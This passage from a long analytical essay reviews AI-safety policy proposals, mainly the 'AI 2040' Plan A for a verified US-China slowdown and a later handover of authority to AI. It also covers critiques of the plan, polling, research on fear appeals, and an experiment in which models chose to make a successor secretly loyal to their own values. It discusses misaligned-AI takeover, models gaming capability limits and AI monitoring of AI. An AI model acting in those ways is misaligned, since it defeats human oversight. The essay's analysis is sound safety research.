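Kaplan, at Anthropic, objected within days that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Such training could make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the model could stay under the limit. Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, since language models overtook people at predicting text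 years ago, when they were still poor at most jobs. A workable limit would probably need direct tests of dangerous abilities as well.

Advancing in steps also makes sense only if the success of safeguards at one level is good evidence that safeguards will work at the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny this for the step at which AI becomes able to take over. Even if it held for every step, the chance of a mistake would grow with each one. If the companies passed ten limits, and each judgement that the safeguards were adequate had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, there would be a 26% chance of at least one mistake.

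The proposal's value therefore depends largely on who makes those judgements. If each company assesses its own safeguards, the arrangement adds little to the promises that OpenAI and Anthropic have already made, and both would still be tempted to judge their own work adequate when a rival was catching up. An outside body with the power to refuse would turn the proposal into a condition that the companies had to meet. That body would also need some authority over companies that had never signed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have always given fear of those companies as their reason to keep going.

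## AI 2040: a hopeful plan built on delay and an eventual handover to AI

Limits on AI development need someone who can enforce them against every serious competitor. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes how the United States and China might enforce such limits together and so delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this proposal Plan A and presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and as the least bad plan its authors know of.

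The AI Futures Project is a non-profit research group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, reached millions of readers and ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to an interview with him. Critics complained that it offered no practical way to avoid those endings.

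AI 2040 presents its proposal as a year-by-year story in order to test it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fall apart once somebody works through what they would involve. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it suits them. The story therefore tests whether good American decisions would be enough, without assuming that anyone will make them.

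### From a deal with China to superintelligence

AI is the main issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal that China accepts. China's leaders also fear unrest, job losses and losing control of AI. Since they are behind in AI, an enforced tie would suit them. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

First, owners of large data centres and chip factories declare the chips they have bought and sold, and inspectors from each country check the other's sites. Both governments pause all new training, though people can still use existing models. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its listed authors, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors expect governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. But in the scenario itself, according to *What Is AI 2040?*,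 a consultant's guide to the plan (Hamamoto, 2026), each government is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The known chips and all new ones then go to licensed data centres that both governments can inspect.

Even 1.5% would be a lot of hardware, equivalent to 4.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, because the scenario's figures imply a world total of about 280 million. For comparison, Aguirre's speed cap equals about 100,000 connected H100s. But the hidden share becomes much less important as the licensed data centres grow. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, and 4.2 million would be only 0.007% of them.

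Under the plan, research restarts in 2030. Companies have to publish nearly all of it, so that rivals and outside auditors can spot dangerous work and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Governments steer companies towards bigger data centres and away from better algorithms, because people can't recall an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. Each superpower also builds new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each would destroy its own computers there before the other could take them.

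Companies may train and sell models up to a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise at the same rate. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the ceiling. AI systems then spend about five years on alignment research while people confine and monitor them. In 2040, regulators loosen the rules, AI systems receive final authority over some decisions, and careful work towards superintelligence resumes.

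People do very well in the meantime. Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and every American adult receives a yearly dividend that starts at $45,000 and reaches about $1 million by 2035. In the plan's economic model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts that 50% growth in a single year is realistic. The safety measures could work with far less growth, but they might lose public support, since the dividend is one of the main reasons for voters to put up with the restrictions.

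### Reasons against a longer delay

AI 2040 proposes delaying superintelligence by ten years rather than fifty. Alexander's main reason is that the deal could collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

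The hidden chips also limit the delay. AI 2040 calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until people could train dangerous AI on computers a university might own, and inspectors could no longer find every site. Like Bostrom, Alexander counts the other dangers of waiting, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and thinks they would allow a delay of decades but not centuries.

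These reasons also count against an indefinite halt, which the scenario calls Plan S. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S, saying it "might be better than Plan A", but rejects it mainly on the expectation that even a well-run halt would collapse within a decade or so. By then, researchers would have made less progress on alignment because they would have had only weaker AI to study and to help them.

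Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prefers Plan S. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him calling the AI 2040 scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Soares doubts that it would work as written, because he expects people who study alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. He thinks an attempt might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. Supporters of the two plans can work together for some time, because both plans begin by counting chips and pausing training.

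### The authors' odds

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how well each plan would work if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Five of the authors estimated how likely each plan was to happen. The table gives Lifland's median estimates and the range of the five authors' answers, as Hamamoto reports them. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
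|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down under a verified deal | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends its longer lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American regulation slows the companies | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
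| S | Governments halt frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "Other" |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely.

Campaigning for a plan with at most a 15% chance of happening can still make sense. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by about a third of a point, while moving it to Plan C+ adds about half as much. So someone should campaign for Plan C+ instead if the same effort would raise its probability by more than twice as many points. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, thinks the choice is less stark than it looks, because a partial or badly run version of Plan A would still help.

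AI 2040 makes a recommendation its authors agree on, though their confidence in alignment differs widely. Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. They can agree because the recommended plan lets people slow down if alignment turns out to be hard.

AI 2040 doesn't claim that Plan A removes the danger. Its estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under the plan range from 70% to 81%, and it says that "even a good implementation will incur significant existential risk". Hardly anyone would accept a 19% to 30% chance of losing control to AI if there were a safe alternative. AI 2040 accepts it on the grounds that the other plans it compares are worse or, in the case of Plan S, probably wouldn't last.

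### "Selective optimism"

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticise drafts of the scenario, then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the final version. He did so in an essay called *Selective Optimism*. He describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast and says readers can't tell what the authors want from what they merely consider feasible.

Ngo's main example is the handover to AI. In AI 2040, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over to it in 2040. The authors might think this is ideal, or might dislike it but believe that nothing slower is possible. Ngo would want the handover to happen far more slowly, because most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change in two years.

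Mowshowitz writes that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and that Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates their hopes from their concessions. The scenario itself is open about some concessions. By 2035 the average dividend outside the United States is $9,000, less than a hundredth of what Americans get, a gap AI 2040 calls "a concession to political reality". But most people will never open the supplement. Ngo advised removing all dates after the deal begins, since progress should depend on how the research goes. Mowshowitz answers that critics would have ridiculed a story without dates. That may be true of the story, but the title didn't need a date. People who know only the title are likely to remember 2040 without knowing that the handover is supposed to wait for alignment.

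Ngo also thinks AI 2040 takes a race between the United States and China too much for granted. He expects both governments to become frightened of what AI is doing to politics at home, and therefore cautious, well before superintelligence. He adds that experts who keep describing a race may help cause one. Larsen replies that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so the plan has to address that view. I think it is sensible to design the deal for mutual distrust, because inspections are useful even between friendly governments, while a deal that relied on trust could fail disastrously. In August, though, the AI Futures Project wrote that it may be better to start with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement. American regulation would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have fewer advanced American models to learn from.

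Ngo's last objection is that the scenario's "takeoff", the jump from roughly human abilities to far greater ones, is too sharp. He argues that AI has improved enormously on tests but has changed the world much less than people would once have predicted from the scores. He expects control over AI to become about as important in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese armed forces is now. That would be extremely fast, but not a sudden jump to world domination.

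Kokotajlo replied that he broadly sympathised with Ngo's criticisms but rejected the charge that the team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He has published forecasts since 2021 and considers them fairly accurate overall. AI companies' revenue, for instance, has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He added that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the real world, and probably the most important kind. His record is a good reason to take his forecasts for the next year or two seriously, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over AI research, because nobody has seen that yet. However, one of Ngo's examples is already out of date. He wrote that AI had made no far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, and later the same year AI systems settled famous mathematical problems.

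Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to want Plan A. International inspectors and limits on research would be a heavy burden to accept for protection against something that wasn't coming.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasts by AI 2040's authors soon became a problem for its timetable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the use of AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest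 progress, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

Unless companies deliberately slow down, every forecaster in the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

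In *AI 2040*, if nobody intervenes, AI research isn't fully automated until 2030, and a president elected in 2028 makes the deal in 2029. Under the new forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher could exist more than a year before that president takes office. Alexander estimated in July that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, so it might not be ready in time even if work had begun immediately.

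Lifland and colleagues therefore call for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. This keeps Plan A's aim but changes its order, so companies would have to stop before anyone could properly verify that their rivals had stopped too.

Governments could also act alone in the meantime. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half their computing for AI research and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly. A cut of that size would roughly halve the speed of progress in the model Tadepalli used to study Anthropic's acceleration, if research labour stayed the same. Progress that would have taken one year would then take two, which is useful but far short of the decade that Plan A is meant to provide.

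The forecasts may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's study of how far AI is speeding up AI research doesn't show that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else. Those researchers might first need data from other fields, which could take a long time to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. An early pause followed by slower negotiations would meet both conditions. If the forecasts proved wrong, companies could resume work after losing some time.

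### What people would hand over

Plan A ends with a handover, in which AI systems receive final authority over some or all of the decisions that steer society. Alexander divides government into a "policy layer", which people would keep, and a "sovereignty layer", which they would hand to AI systems. The American president and China's leader would still make everyday decisions, but AI systems would control things like nuclear weapons and would refuse if a leader tried to launch missiles during a coup.

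Alexander thinks the handover could happen around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned. Those systems would be about as capable as top human experts, since aligning a superintelligence is harder. One purpose of the handover is to make further waiting safer, because no leader could then start a nuclear war or break the deal. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, Alexander would give them that long.

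In the scenario itself, people hand AI more than a veto over weapons. They give it more and more institutions and equipment, until they can no longer shut everything down.

Alexander considers a wider range of possibilities in another essay, *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, lists his five versions:

- Kemalist AI
- President Claude
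- Parliament of Angels
- Night Watchman
- God

Two of the names come from politics. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed governments it thought had betrayed the republic. Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" to mean a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. The sovereignty layer in Plan A resembles both.

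"God" is much more radical. People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours this version.

Even a limited handover, which gives an AI system only a few powers, requires great confidence that the system is aligned. A misaligned system that controlled every nuclear weapon could probably take any other power too. If the system is aligned, a limited handover is safer than a full one, because people would still make most decisions for themselves.

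### How sure would people have to be?

One way to check an AI system is to test its behavior. If it passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 10,000 similar cases. But the "no second try" problem applies here too, because nobody can test how the system would behave with authority that people could never take back.

A mathematical proof would avoid the problem of sampling. Alexander hopes researchers will use the pause to replace today's AI with a kind they can prove to be aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. As with the proofs Aguirre wants, people would first have to specify what to prove. "Respect the constitution" is hard to turn into a theorem when judges disagree about what the constitution requires.

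People couldn't read all of the AI systems' work themselves, so they would also rely on the systems to check one another. Suppose five systems look for a dangerous fault and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000, but if they all miss the same faults, it is still 10%. Systems trained on much the same human writing could easily make the same mistakes.

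In the end regulators have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the authors include a branch of the story in which they approve flawed safety cases. They would be working under pressure. Suppose people are 95% confident that the systems are aligned, and the deal has a 5% chance of collapsing in the next year. If it collapsed, the chance of avoiding takeover would fall to the 25% that Lifland gives for a race. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if confidence would rise to some level c for which

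0.95 × c + 0.05 × 0.25 > 0.95

which means c has to be above 98.7%. If a year's research would raise it only to 98%, the better choice is to hand over now, with a 5% chance of an irreversible mistake. If the deal had only a 1% chance of collapsing, waiting would be worthwhile as long as confidence rose above 95.7%.

The calculation slightly undervalues waiting, since years of alignment research would probably improve people's chances in a new race. Still, the more fragile the deal, the sooner people should hand over to AI, and the less certain they will be when they do. AI 2040 calls for great certainty, but its reasons for not waiting longer are also reasons to accept less certainty.

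A trial period might help, in which people give AI systems control of some weapons for ten years but keep the right to take it back. However, a president planning a coup would take it back before acting. One compromise would be to require several governments to agree before anyone could revoke the AI's authority. No single plotter could then remove this safeguard, but the world could still correct a mistake. Researchers would need to verify that the AI would give way when those governments agreed, which is difficult but easier than verifying that it would always make good decisions.

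### When alignment succeeds and people still lose something

Avoiding an AI takeover doesn't guarantee a great future. Lifland's median estimates for Plan A are a 28% chance of takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of a great future. Subtracting medians gives only an approximate remainder, but the roughly 30% left over suggests that he considers a disappointing future without an AI takeover about as likely as a takeover. Such a future could come about if a small group seized power. AI 2040 warns that, in a race, a chief executive or president who controls an aligned superintelligence could use it to become a dictator.

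Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, thinks that even the plan's intended ending is a kind of failure, because people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in that world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. She reports that views like the plan's are common in San Francisco, and that an employee of a leading AI company told her he could see no other path for humanity after superintelligence.

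Her objection is more serious for Alexander's "God" than for Plan A, in which people keep running everyday policy. Democracies already take some decisions away from politicians. Courts can strike down laws, and central banks often set interest rates. An AI that prevented coups might even protect elections.

However, voters can eventually replace judges or change a constitution, and they couldn't do the same to an AI system that nobody could switch off. It would also be hard to separate sovereignty from policy. If a president postponed an election because of an emergency, the AI that controlled the weapons would have to decide whether this was a lawful policy or a coup, so people would have given up the final say when self-government was most at risk.

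A referendum could supply some of the consent that Teslo finds missing, but it wouldn't be enough if the decision were irreversible, because today's voters would be deciding for everyone born later. MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures open, and an irreversible handover could close off some of them. Ngo adds that a coordinated handover seems to require international regulators to run it, but that each country's citizens might want to decide for themselves how much influence AI should have.

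Some people would reply that a fully aligned AI could not take away anything that people really valued. If alignment means doing what humanity intends, and most people intend to govern themselves, an AI that ruled them against their wishes would be misaligned, however kind it was. This reply turns Teslo's complaint into a question about what alignment includes. The complaint still stands, because anyone proposing a positive vision still has to say which decisions people would keep.

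Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to a handover even if the AI is benevolent. One incident that troubled him was a friend's new world record for a computer-assisted run through the video game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never played the game competitively and set the record by prompting Anthropic's Claude for a couple of days, without needing to learn how to do it. A civilisation could similarly become richer and wiser while its people did less and less of what they used to find worthwhile.

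### Is there an alternative to handover?

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, while the general public strongly dislikes the idea. AI companies now deny that they are planning one. Amodei rejected the idea in late November, after Axios reported that executives outside Anthropic were criticising it as a common view inside the company. Williams argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers Amodei's denial consistent with everything he has said in public.

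Mowshowitz is more interested in what the companies would do instead, and he doesn't think they know. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for example, hopes that people can use closely monitored AI to stay in control and to keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks the other proposals are either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only alternative he knows of that would be better than a handover is not to build superintelligence.

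Plan A contains a version of that alternative. In the years after 2035, people have AI as capable as the best human experts and still hold final authority. They could decide to stay there. That would preserve much of what Teslo wants to protect and provide most of the medical benefits, although many people would still lose their jobs. But the agreement between the United States and China would have to last indefinitely, and Plan A proposes a handover partly because its authors don't expect the agreement to last that long.

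## What hopeful visions and warnings do to readers, voters and AI models

Any plan to slow AI down needs voters who will put up with its restrictions, perhaps for decades. Campaigners for a ban hope to win them over with warnings, while some writers of hopeful visions believe people follow goals more readily than prohibitions. Both groups could be right about superintelligence and still be wrong about how readers react.

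### What the polls show

Many Americans already worry that AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said "too quickly", though Democrats were more likely to say so.

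Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." This doesn't tell us how likely they think extinction is, because people can worry about a danger they consider improbable. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the subject of most warnings about superintelligence.

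Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five, but the wording of the questions changed the numbers a lot. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took a middle option. In a Quinnipiac survey from March, which asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

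People can be both worried and hopeful about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes both attitudes in its title, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports optimism about scientific advances and a wish to slow development without stopping it. An author who promises cures may be telling many readers what they already believe.

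Few polls ask about superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until somebody proves it safe and controllable. That figure doesn't separate supporters of a permanent prohibition from supporters of a conditional one.

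The same poll found that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, presented this in a press release from the institute as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% would include people who were unsure or who wanted fast development with regulation. When Quinnipiac offered several options for the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down.

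### Why polls can't identify the message

When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Concern was therefore already more common than excitement a year before ChatGPT appeared, and well before the best-known public warnings about extinction.

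Those warnings may have added to it, but so may many other things. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He could give a pollster the same answer as a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Jacob Coxon's warning about AI companies spread so widely in September 2026 that it was almost a natural test of whether warnings change public opinion. Yet AP-NORC's figure later that month was 64%, very close to the 63% who said "too quickly" in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September.

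The warning may still have had an effect. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the two figures for pace aren't strictly comparable. People might also have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life. YouGov did find concern rising quickly. To measure the warning's effect, researchers would need to know what the same public would have thought without it.

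### Do extinction warnings distract people?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

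So the event probably persuaded newcomers, at least for an evening. But the attendees had chosen to come, some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, and there was no comparison group. The experts' reaction also suggests the effect may not extend to people who have already heard the arguments.

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different messages. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget about discrimination and other present problems. In three online experiments, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how much various dangers worried them.

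The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In a summary quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes reports a total sample of 10,800 and says that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of catastrophe. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi argues that public debate shouldn't treat the two kinds of danger as "either-or".

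This is good evidence that the complaint is wrong about ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose what goes in it, even if she worries about everything. Reading headlines is also much less exposure than reading a book.

### Fear works better with something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

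The average effect was a modest 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message would be closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger and that doing so would work. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. It drew on a much smaller set of experiments, which varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it.

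A campaigner who says that disaster is nearly certain may therefore be weakening her message. She could keep her estimate of what will happen if companies race, but add that governments can stop them and name a bill that readers can support. A good warning needs some hope in it, so the choice between hope and fear is also less stark.

These results may apply less well to AI. A smoker can quit and gets most of the benefit herself, but a reader who writes to her representative about superintelligence has almost no chance of changing the outcome alone, so it is harder to tell her honestly that her action will work. Experts also disagree enormously about AI, while hardly anyone now disputes that smoking kills. On the other hand, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages had larger effects when they asked for a single action than for a repeated one, and signing a petition is easier than giving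 up cigarettes.

Climate change is a closer comparison because it also needs collective action. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Text that provoked negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by about 12%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies the most, but only by 2.6%. None of the 11 persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less.

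So the message that people share most may not win the most support for a policy, and someone who judged AI warnings by how many people shared them could easily pick the wrong one. The climate results may be a poor guide to the size of the effects for AI messages, since many people made up their minds about the climate long ago and have thought much less about superintelligence.

### The missing comparison

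*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages on six themes, and 1,063 people saw them in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last.

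They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about their own deaths. That explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. It may matter more whether people can picture the threat, as they can with a bomb.

The method also ranks the 18 messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them would have moved people. A message that few find compelling might still be the only one that wins support for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who becomes active because of a chatbot's effect on children may campaign only for age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such concerns will create demand for broader regulation, but they didn't test this.

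None of the six themes was hopeful. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment that also lacked a hopeful text. AI experts read either one of three warnings about technology or, as a baseline, a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a developed positive vision with a warning and measured what readers then supported or did. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closest, since one group saw headlines about benefits, but they measured worry. Claims that hopeful visions motivate people better than warnings, or that they lull people into complacency, are therefore guesses.

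Researchers could fairly easily run such a trial by giving people a hopeful essay, a warning, both or neither, and later checking who had written to a politician and what they had asked for. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect a third as large as the average fear appeal's. They should also vary the named author. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the same vision might persuade people if it came from a doctor but put them off if it came from a chief executive. Candour may not help insiders much either, since many people took Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction for a blunder or an advertisement.

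### Messages that recruit builders

The most important effect of a message may be on the few readers who go on to build AI, and even a perfect survey of voters could miss it. Suppose a book has 10 million readers and one in 100,000 of them joins an AI company because of it. That adds 100 researchers, but an experiment with 10,800 people would probably not include even one such reader.

Both hopeful visions and warnings may draw ambitious people into building advanced AI. Laine and Hinder point out that DeepMind and OpenAI began as hugely ambitious projects, and that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. They also recall that OpenAI's Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AI. An ambitious reader can believe Yudkowsky's warnings about how powerful superintelligence would be and still expect to build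 it more carefully than everyone else.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a text by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, with Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto and a text by critics of present-day AI. They argue that all three movements present the future of AI as largely predetermined, which would be another thing that warnings and utopias have in common. A reader who believes that superintelligence is coming anyway has less reason to stay out of the field. But the description is unfair to MIRI, which calls for governments to halt development and so plainly thinks they could.

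These stories don't show how many people a message recruits, or whether those people would have gone into AI anyway. Warnings also lead some people to leave the field, as Coxon's resignation suggests, and others to take up alignment research. But even a small effect could matter. If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, a famous warning that brings superintelligence forward by six months raises a 20% risk to about 21%. To offset that increase, the warning would have to raise the chance of a completely effective ban by about five percentage points.

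The same calculation applies to a hopeful vision, which has the further disadvantage that it may appeal to investors. An author can reduce the danger in either case by making the condition for building superintelligence as memorable as the description of its power.

### Models that read about AI

Companies train AI models on vast amounts of text, including discussion of AI. Laine and Hinder worried that a model might use such text to predict how an AI is supposed to act, and then act that way. If so, writing about treacherous AI could help to produce it.

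*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by comparing four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, describing how AI systems acted in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

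They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had written documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

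| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples made a large difference, even on questions they hadn't been written to match. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. They raised the rate by six percentage points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A model that answered at random would score 50%. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter removed neutral and hopeful text as well as warnings, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing the warnings alone.

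After this stage, companies train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of that. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. Even the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily discourage behaviour that a model already recognises. But some versions that received the bad examples only towards the end of training remained worse than the ordinary model.

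The experiment has important limits. The models were far smaller than today's best, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. The models only had to choose between two described actions, which is very different from working for days with access to real computers. The good examples also did not prevent another known problem, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

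Most of what people have written about superhuman AI is grim, and larger models might be more sensitive to what people write. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites other evidence that models learn characters from their training text. It also cites Hubinger's concern that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman.

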